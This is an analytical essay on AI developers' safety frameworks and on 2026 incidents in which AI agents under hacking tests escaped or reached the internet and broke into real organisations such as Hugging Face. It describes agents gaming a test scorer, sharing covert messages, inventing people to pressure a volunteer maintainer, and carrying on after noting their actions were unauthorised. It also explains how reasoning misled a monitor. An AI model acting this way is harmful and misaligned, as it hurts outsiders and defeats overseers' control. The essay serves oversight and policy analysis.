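| **Who decides** | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
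| **Internal use and testing** | Risk reports cover some internal models, including any that do large-scale autonomous research | Safeguards during development at Critical | Safeguards for high-risk internal use at the AI-research and stealth levels, but not at the misuse levels |

None of Anthropic's thresholds covers hacking, despite Mythos Preview's success in AISI's simulated attack. METR listed cyber operations among the risks that an earlier version of the policy covered. Anthropic now limits the policy to the most severe risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and deals with other harms elsewhere, for example in its usage policy. This is a reasonable way to define a catastrophe, but it means a series of cyberattacks on hospitals probably wouldn't cross any of the policy's thresholds.

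Google DeepMind has a threshold for hacking, but recommends only moderate security for models that reach it. That is slightly above the second of five levels in a scheme by RAND, an American research organisation. Google DeepMind reasons that if someone stole such a model, society could adapt and defenders could automate their defences, so stronger security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation. This leaves part of the work to defenders, many of whom lack the time or money for it.

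All three frameworks cover release more fully than activity inside the laboratory. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, because it thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to prevent misuse by its own staff. When a model reaches the company's capability levels for AI research or stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight), it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use, but not for further development. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed before. That analysis may be useful to regulators, but it can't contain an agent that has already reached a network it wasn't supposed to access.

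Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff or models. Of the company's measures, this one would help most with actions that models take without instruction. Anthropic lists it under its threshold for automated research, which has proved hard to define. The company counts the threshold as met if its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a large boost from AI tools doesn't count if other factors slow progress by as much.

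In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic activated part of its safety policy the same month.

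California law now makes precise promises riskier for AI companies than vague ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that the state can fine a large developer up to $1m each time it violates its own published framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate documents for their legal duties. When OpenAI (2026) published its version in May, it explained that its Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy positions, complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker framework for compliance, with nothing binding on internal use, in a list that the blogger Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

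### OpenAI's cyber rating, from High to Critical

In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, High for hacking as a precaution. It was the first OpenAI model to get that rating at launch. High means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. In the passages that METR quotes, OpenAI promises "robust and effective" safeguards before it releases such a model, and suitable security controls while developing it.

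Critical means a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm "with no ready precedent". At this level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In August, OpenAI announced that it suspected GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It had formed the suspicion the day before, after several days of evaluations and advice from experts. The rating had been confirmed by the time OpenAI released the model in September, and the company limited the most dangerous hacking functions to selected users.

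OpenAI was right to act on suspicion both times. Proving that a model has a dangerous ability can take weeks, and the model may be running as an agent on the company's computers during that time. If the company waited for proof before tightening its controls, its protection would be weakest during the period when it had the least information about the model.

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, between these two ratings. The agent was taking a test with its safety classifiers off, so a promise to have good safeguards by release couldn't have prevented it. Even the Critical requirement applies only once the developer suspects that a model has the ability, and a model can acquire it between rounds of tests. A developer could reduce this delay by forecasting which level its next model will reach and putting the stricter controls in place before training starts.

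It is also unclear how good the safeguards have to be. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the revision, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly don't say how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In terms of the formula, OpenAI promises to reduce the share of attempts that get through but doesn't say to what level. An outsider therefore couldn't tell from the framework whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

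### When a rival takes fewer precautions

Strict safeguards slow a developer down and drive away customers, and attackers may be able to use a rival's model instead. All three companies have kept the option of responding to this.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release happened, judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Google DeepMind applies the same idea in its ordinary assessment of misuse, treating its own release as less likely to add to the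 risk if a similar public model has weaker safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) made a larger change in version 3.0 of its policy, announced on 24 February. It dropped its unilateral promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. By mid-2025, it had already reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on several developers. If a careful company pauses and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

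In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will wait until it matches their precautions. Neither promise applies if several companies are close in capability and some are careless, which seems the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then. If it decides to go ahead mainly because rivals create much of the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

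The argument that a safeguard is pointless because attackers can use a rival's model is weaker when that model is harder to misuse. Suppose half of the attackers whom a safeguard stops go to an equally capable rival model, and half of those get past its safeguards. The original safeguard keeps three quarters of its benefit. Dropping it makes sense only if nearly everyone it stops can get the same help elsewhere, or if it is very expensive. The argument is also dangerous when every company uses it. If five developers each add a risk that looks small next to the risk from the other four, the argument gives none of them a reason to reduce it. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against their competitors' could weaken their standards together.

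The argument doesn't work for accidents during testing. If a laboratory's agent breaks into a hospital, the damage is just as large whether or not other laboratories are careless. Google DeepMind's lists of factors reflect this. They include rivals' models for assessing safeguards against misuse, but not for assessing safeguards against models that might escape human control. Anthropic could reply that careful testing takes time and that everyone gains if a careful company stays ahead. That may be true, but it is much harder to check than whether a test network has an open connection.

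Opinions differ on whether Anthropic should have dropped its promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI welcomes the risk reports that came with the change, though these still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

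This honesty has a drawback. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone who helped METR develop such policies, says that one original aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because they couldn't train the next model without them. A company that may proceed without them is under less pressure. Anthropic hopes to restore some of that pressure by publishing a list of goals and grading its own progress against them.

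Calvin sees the dropped promise as evidence that Anthropic doesn't live up to its reputation for caution. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, responded by listing costly decisions it had made, including delaying Mythos, filtering biology requests very strictly and supporting California's AI law. He also argues that a company at the frontier can get others to copy its good practices. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also gets others to race by racing to the frontier itself.

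Anthropic's later conduct offers evidence for both sides. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. He also said that it had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on safeguards, and that no incident had prompted the delay. So a developer can slow down without a binding promise to do so. But according to The Straits Times, Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one his company adopted. The gap is roughly what one would expect if competition limits how far a company will go alone.

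### Whether the safeguards work

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is in charge. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting what others already do.

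Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has described yet, so the usual categories of weapons and hacking may leave out the next way a model harms outsiders. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, which leaves the last step of the procedure almost entirely to the judgement of whoever is deciding. Plans for a loss of control over AI were also very weak, and often described research instead of precautions. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

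Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had promised, so the scores don't show that Anthropic's models were safer than Cohere's. They acknowledge that practice may differ and that scoring involves judgement. The benchmark also comes from earlier work by SaferAI, so a company that manages risk differently might score badly. The grades also predate Anthropic's current policy and Google DeepMind's current framework. Still, it would be difficult to hold a company to a promise if the company hasn't specified what it will do.

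AI Lab Watch's post makes a different complaint, about evidence. A company can show that a model is safe by showing that it lacks dangerous abilities, or by showing that its safeguards are good enough to contain them. Until early 2025 the leading companies mostly claimed the former. By that August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their best models might help extremists to make biological weapons, so their claims of safety now depended on safeguards. The post found decent evidence for Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, though not a complete safety case. It found almost no information about Google DeepMind's. xAI claimed that its model refused nearly all harmful requests, but the model answered direct questions about making sarin, a nerve gas. (The post allows that xAI may have meant its filters to be narrow.)

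It expresses more concern about theft of the model weights, and presumes that Anthropic couldn't have met its original security standard. In May 2025, just before it had to meet that standard, Anthropic changed it to no longer require protection against many insiders. Anthropic says the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. This explanation is plausible, but the timing makes it less convincing.

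These judgements are more than a year old, and companies have done more testing since. Anthropic set a goal of building a way to attack its own chemical and biological weapons filters that would find at least as much as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for discovering ways round the filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed this goal in October 2026 with an automated system, after comparing it with bounties run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The comparison is demanding, but Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal didn't cover hacking.

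Even a good attack system mainly finds weaknesses in the safeguards and doesn't directly measure the share of real attempts that will get through, which the formula uses. If a developer makes 150 independent attempts to get past its safeguards and all of them fail, it can be about 95% confident that the true share is below 2%. To show that the share is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 failures in a row. But real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure and share what works. In the hospital example, a 2% share meant $10m of expected harm a year. If someone published a trick that let every attempt through, the expected harm would rise to $500m a year until the developer blocked it, even though the model hadn't changed.

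## What went wrong when models under test reached outside systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had got into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. In most of these cases, a simple check would probably have prevented the harm, or somebody already had information that justified stopping the test.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 problems in which an agent must exploit software flaws, and 198 of them had never been solved by an OpenAI model. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents found a way out of the test environment.

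The first signs came in May, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, on an internal service that supplied software packages. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. Either was a good reason to halt the runs until someone could explain it. But the leaders who handled the trouble in July didn't realize that agents were communicating on this scale, and in August OpenAI was still reviewing how it had dealt with the early signs. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some of these signs "could" have triggered an earlier response, but it wrote "should" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day.

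On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the internal service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other machines. They knew which run was responsible, so OpenAI could have stopped it that day, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to. The alert may have looked harmless because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity like network scanning. The staff may also have been unsure whose decision it was, as OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

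The agents used the service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found evidence that an intruder had administrator control. They took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and reported a flaw to the software's supplier. It resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of the response could have paused the evaluations for longer, but according to OpenAI they didn't see the importance of the message board, which the company's responders had found eight days earlier.

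The restart is harder to defend than the advice of 27 June. By 7 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal system through a flaw that the supplier hadn't known about. This was already a control incident, meaning that an agent's uninstructed actions had broken the limits its operator set. Repairing the flaw didn't change the agents' tendency to look for another one. Under Hand's test, the burden of waiting was a few more days without some test results. OpenAI only had to foresee that the agents might get out again, not that they would attack Hugging Face in particular.

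The models got out the next day. On 10 July they found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the company's live systems. OpenAI didn't stop them because nobody there knew. OpenAI had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flags dangerous plans. It monitored many training runs and most of OpenAI's internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says its August system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. By then it had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the July version might have done worse.

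Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on its own network, where agents had gained administrator access to a group of research machines. OpenAI linked this activity to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. It might have taken longer to make the connection if the agents had not also accessed OpenAI's own systems.

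Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used someone's account at another service. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

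METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off their answers as proper solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check whether the problems had been solved properly, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Early reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce answers within hours of finding each other.

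OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not a check on OpenAI's account of its own decisions in May and June.

### Test environments left open by mistake

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 evaluation runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations. All three incidents involved test environments built by Irregular, the contractor that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, when in fact they did. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden information they had to retrieve.

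In the most damaging case, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real company's web address. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for less than an hour, but 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems.

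In the third break-in, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real. This looked encouraging in July, but when Anthropic later replayed the run from points partway through, the model usually kept attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, and had found the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything. The search took little effort once the company had a reason to look, but it was incomplete. In August, Anthropic found that it had missed some runs with internet access. One of them contained a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the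 search to about 481 million transcripts, including training and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

The same kind of mistake affected other developers. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test at Irregular, again because an invented target had the same name as a real site. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models also reached the internet and compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing them. None of these models had to get past a barrier to get online.

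Irregular declined to say whether there were incidents beyond those the three developers announced, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, also gave no total, so it is uncertain how many outsiders these tests affected.

### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI also had an incident in the last week of July. Its researchers had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a simulated hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, mostly in one long sequence, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

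In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because a person was alert. Like Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, this maintainer was the last safeguard and did not know they were part of a test.

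The agents' activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. The team had relied on general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran.

AISI had clear warning that models might break the rules of a test. On 21 July, it had reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in hacking evaluations by taking actions that were out of scope or that the instructions prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The same day, OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Four days later, AISI started an evaluation with internet access enabled. It says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that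 judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against conflating an agent that escapes its test environment with one that exceeds its authority. The table separates the cases by how the models got online.

| | OpenAI's own test | Tests at Irregular | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How models got online** | Agents escaped from an environment meant to be closed | Someone left the environment open by mistake | AISI allowed it |
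| **Known effect** | Break-in at Hugging Face, with smaller effects elsewhere | Break-ins by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models | Attempts to deceive real people; no harm found |
| **Time before anyone noticed** | About a week after the break-in | Up to seven months | About three days |
| **Missing precaution** | Stopping after earlier warnings; monitoring the agents' reasoning | Checking the connection; reading the records | Limiting what agents could reach; live monitoring |

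An escape is the hardest of these failures to prevent, because the developer has to guard against flaws it doesn't know about. The fact that OpenAI's agents found one doesn't by itself show that the company was careless. The case against OpenAI rests on what it did after the warnings. An open connection is easier to prevent. Nobody had any warning of the problem, but testing the connection before the exercise would have been enough. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures".

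Testers who grant access on purpose face a trade-off. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports Irregular's argument that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test, since real attackers use the internet, and that unrealistic tests leave the public less safe after release. This is a good reason to let agents fetch tools, but it doesn't justify letting them create accounts or send messages to strangers. AISI had already been using finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

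### Faulty tests or misaligned models

People have explained these events in two ways. One is that the models did roughly what a hacking exercise requires, and the people who set it up made mistakes. The other is that the models were misaligned, meaning they pursued the task in ways their developers didn't want and had tried to train out of them.

Anthropic's first explanation, on 30 July, was that its incidents were closer to an operational failure, because the models had been given false information and had written in their reasoning that the real systems were part of a simulation. A configuration error was still the immediate cause, but in September Anthropic thought that the error had also exposed misaligned behaviour, and that it had been wrong to infer what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

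Anthropic concluded from experiments on the Mythos 5 run that the model had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue. Researchers restarted the model partway through the run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the history of the run were much more likely to recognise a real system.

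Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A sentence in the instructions about which systems were off limits might therefore have protected the company, but relying on the same sentence with Mythos 5 would be risky.

Anthropic also traced part of the problem to a training choice that no contractor could have made or corrected. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released that version. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

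OpenAI accepts both explanations. In support of misalignment, it found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. Some agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on. Others read the message board and refused to join in, so the set-up alone can't explain what the agents did.

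OpenAI's set-up lacked the protections that its customers' models run with. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The impossible problems mattered too, since 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved. Similarly, AISI found that errors in its instructions had led some agents to think they couldn't succeed within the rules, but other agents broke the rules even with correct instructions.

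If the test set-up were the whole problem, a developer could meet its duty by checking connections, stating the limits of each exercise, removing impossible tasks and watching the runs. It could share most of that work with a contractor. If the models are misaligned, the duty starts in training and continues after the test, because the same model may later work inside the company or for customers. The developer also can't relax containment just because a model behaves well.

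Misalignment can weaken monitoring as well. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. OpenAI's confidence in monitors that read an agent's reasoning may be justified for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they often discussed openly what they were doing. But Anthropic's result suggests that a developer should also have a monitor that sees only actions.

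Neither a faulty set-up nor misalignment excuses a developer that runs its own test, because it both built the environment and trained the model. When an outsider runs the test, attributing the problem to a faulty set-up rather than misalignment shifts the blame from the developer to the tester. Anthropic's change of mind is more believable because it went against the company's own interest.

### When a contractor runs the test

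The companies' accounts of the open connection at Irregular don't quite agree. Irregular says it provided internet access unintentionally, while Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said that the environments had internet access to make them realistic, and that the developers and the contractor hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If the source is right, the failure was partly due to that incomplete agreement, and each company could have prevented it by asking.

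Irregular could have prevented the open connection with the least effort. It had built the environments, and checking them once could have protected the tests of at least three developers. It had also chosen the names of the fictional targets. Irregular told CyberScoop that it normally checks that a target isn't a real company, but failed to do so here through "human oversight".

Anthropic had written the instructions, supplied models without their usual safeguards, and held the transcripts. It knew more than Irregular about what its models could do. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have tested the connection beforehand, watched the logs live, or read the records more carefully afterwards. If either company had noticed the January break-in, they could probably have prevented the later ones.

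Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible way to organise repairs, but it doesn't amount to accepting legal liability. The same rule would also make sense for dealing with victims. A company that finds an intruder in its database can't know which of two firms left a connection open, and a small contractor may be unable to pay for a large loss. The developer chose the contractor, gains from the test and can refuse to supply the model. It should therefore be liable to outsiders for the whole harm, and recover the contractor's share under their contract. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), by the law professor Keith Porcaro, goes further and proposes making a model's host and its user jointly liable however careful they were.

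Under this rule, the contract must still make the contractor pay for its own carelessness. If the developer always paid, Irregular would have less reason to check its network. The contract must also specify in writing whether the model has internet access, which systems it may touch, who is monitoring the run, and who can stop it.

The rule fits a government tester less well. AISI chose the task, the internet access and the monitoring for its test. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the models and let AISI switch off the filters, but they weren't running the test. AISI should answer for the set-up, and the developers for any misalignment they could reasonably have found and corrected. Giving developers control of the whole test would reduce the risk of confusion but would also let them make the test easier. A developer could instead insist on proof that the environment is contained before handing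 over a model without safeguards, and leave the choice of tasks to the tester.

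## Preparing, stopping and restarting dangerous tests

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices are voluntary, but anyone who must approve a hacking test, or judge afterwards whether someone ran one with care, can use them as a checklist. They are grouped into five stages. The first four (prepare, detect, respond and recover) cover the test itself, and the last covers reporting.

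The "super intelligence" in the document's title means artificial intelligence, not machines cleverer than people. A recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### What counts as an incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident but didn't become one.

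The agencies' definition covers "implicit" limits, so operators can't excuse an agent on the grounds that nobody told it the rule. AISI hadn't told the agents in its July test to leave strangers alone, because it had assumed that models with safety training didn't need to be told. Under the definition, an agent that pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code still broke the limits of the exercise. Operators can't blame a faulty set-up either, since the agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a weakness created by human error.

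The definition leaves out actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. The exclusion makes sense for studying why agents misbehave, but it is a bad rule for deciding when to stop a test. Staff who respond to an alert usually don't know yet why the agent is misbehaving, and the outsider's loss is the same whatever the cause. The cause also shouldn't have affected the decision to stop the test at Irregular in which the operator named an invented target and the model attacked a real company of that name. A developer could argue that the model was following instructions, but the developer should still have stopped the run.

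Frances Green, a lawyer who serves on a task force of NIST's AI consortium, predicts in the National Law Review that the practices will become a benchmark for reasonable care, although the agencies state that the practices aren't legal guidance. She expects the definitions to appear in contracts, insurers' questionnaires and requests for evidence in lawsuits. Her prediction fits Hand's test. Someone who sues for negligence has to point to a precaution that the developer should have taken, and a government list makes it harder for the developer to reply that nobody had thought of it. The list is weaker evidence about the July tests, which took place before it existed. But much of it wasn't new to security staff, because the agencies built it on NIST's existing guidance for handling cyber incidents.

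The benchmark may also change. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident guide and may add material on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

### Approving a test

The person approving a test should ask what decision depends on the result. If the company will apply its strictest safeguards to a model whatever the score, it gains little from trying again to measure the model's best performance.

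Repeating a test also adds risk. In AISI's July evaluation, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned action against outsiders. At that rate, three runs would have about a 50% chance of including at least one such case, and ten runs about a 90% chance. These figures are rough because agents reused accounts that others had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI offers a free tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. It's meant to save computing, but it would also expose outsiders to fewer runs.

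The approver should also ask whether the agent can complete the task with the tools and access it has. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to break into an internal service to get online. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task, and the task didn't involve hacking, so checking only hacking tests would have missed the problem. Some evaluations need unsolved problems to find the limit of a model's ability. In those cases, the approver should assume that agents will look for ways to succeed outside the rules.

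**Internet access and missing safeguards should each be justified separately.** When agents need the internet only to fetch tools, as in AISI's July test, staff can often download the tools beforehand. If an agent needs a connection, the agencies recommend allowing only a short list of addresses and routing traffic through a monitored gateway. They also recommend giving each agent only the access its task needs and using fresh infrastructure for each run. OpenAI had given many agents the same password for its internal software service, which is partly how agents in separate runs came to share messages. The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so an approver shouldn't accept a plan that depends on a single barrier.

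A test of hacking ability has to remove the refusals and filters that would stop an agent from attacking the mock target, but it can leave other safeguards on. OpenAI ran its July test without the system that reviews what its customers' agents do, and later found that this system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Whoever approves a test can ask for a reason for removing each safeguard instead of accepting "safeguards off" as a single setting.

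The agencies call for a structured risk assessment before training, testing or deployment. A good one would name the people and companies outside the test who could be harmed, such as the owner of a real website that shares a target's name, companies whose leaked passwords an agent might find, and volunteers who review code from strangers. The agencies single out any channel through which an agent could copy its own weights or run a model unmonitored. These channels deserve priority because shutting down the test wouldn't stop a copy already running elsewhere.

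TechRadar's writer complains that the document addresses laboratories, although none of the organisations hurt since July was training or testing an agent at the time. The writer, whose company sells security, makes ten recommendations for potential victims, including keeping their own records where an agent can't alter them. The advice is sensible for a business with a security team, but it wouldn't have helped the volunteer who had to judge a stranger's code.

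The agencies want tests to start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs, which is practical because no chief executive can review 122 runs separately. However, an approval can become outdated, as AISI found when it kept allowing internet access that it had judged acceptable for weaker models. An approval should therefore lapse when the model improves, the agents get more access, or an alert remains unexplained.

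The agencies don't define a satisfactory level of risk, so leaders could approve a dangerous test because nobody told them about earlier trouble. Whoever signs off on a test should receive a written list of unresolved alerts. In July, such a list might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the agents' message board.

### Approving a training run

Approving a large training run is harder, because the model that might escape doesn't exist yet. The model may be much more capable by the end of the run than at the start, so evidence that the environment can contain the current version isn't enough.

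A developer could write a safety case before the run, using evidence to argue that the environment will contain the model as it improves. Approval would cover training only up to a stated level of ability, and the company would have to approve the run again before training past it. This would be more demanding than the agencies' risk assessment, which has to satisfy leadership but doesn't have to prove a particular claim. It would also be slower, and Barrett and colleagues warn that leaders might approve an argument they don't understand.

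A leak during training can also affect the model itself. The research agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had trained while the earlier message board and unintended internet access existed. Repairing the leak doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. If a model has learned from the leak, the developer may have to return to a version saved before it and lose the training since then. For incidents during training, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning repairs that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. For example, a company that trained a model only to stop leaving visible messages might teach it to hide them.

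### Watching and stopping

During a test, somebody on duty needs to see what the agents are doing and have the authority to stop them. They also need a written description of what the agents may access. In a hacking test, for example, the agents are supposed to scan the mock company's network but not the laboratory's own. Without the description, staff may mistake a scan of the laboratory's network for part of the task.

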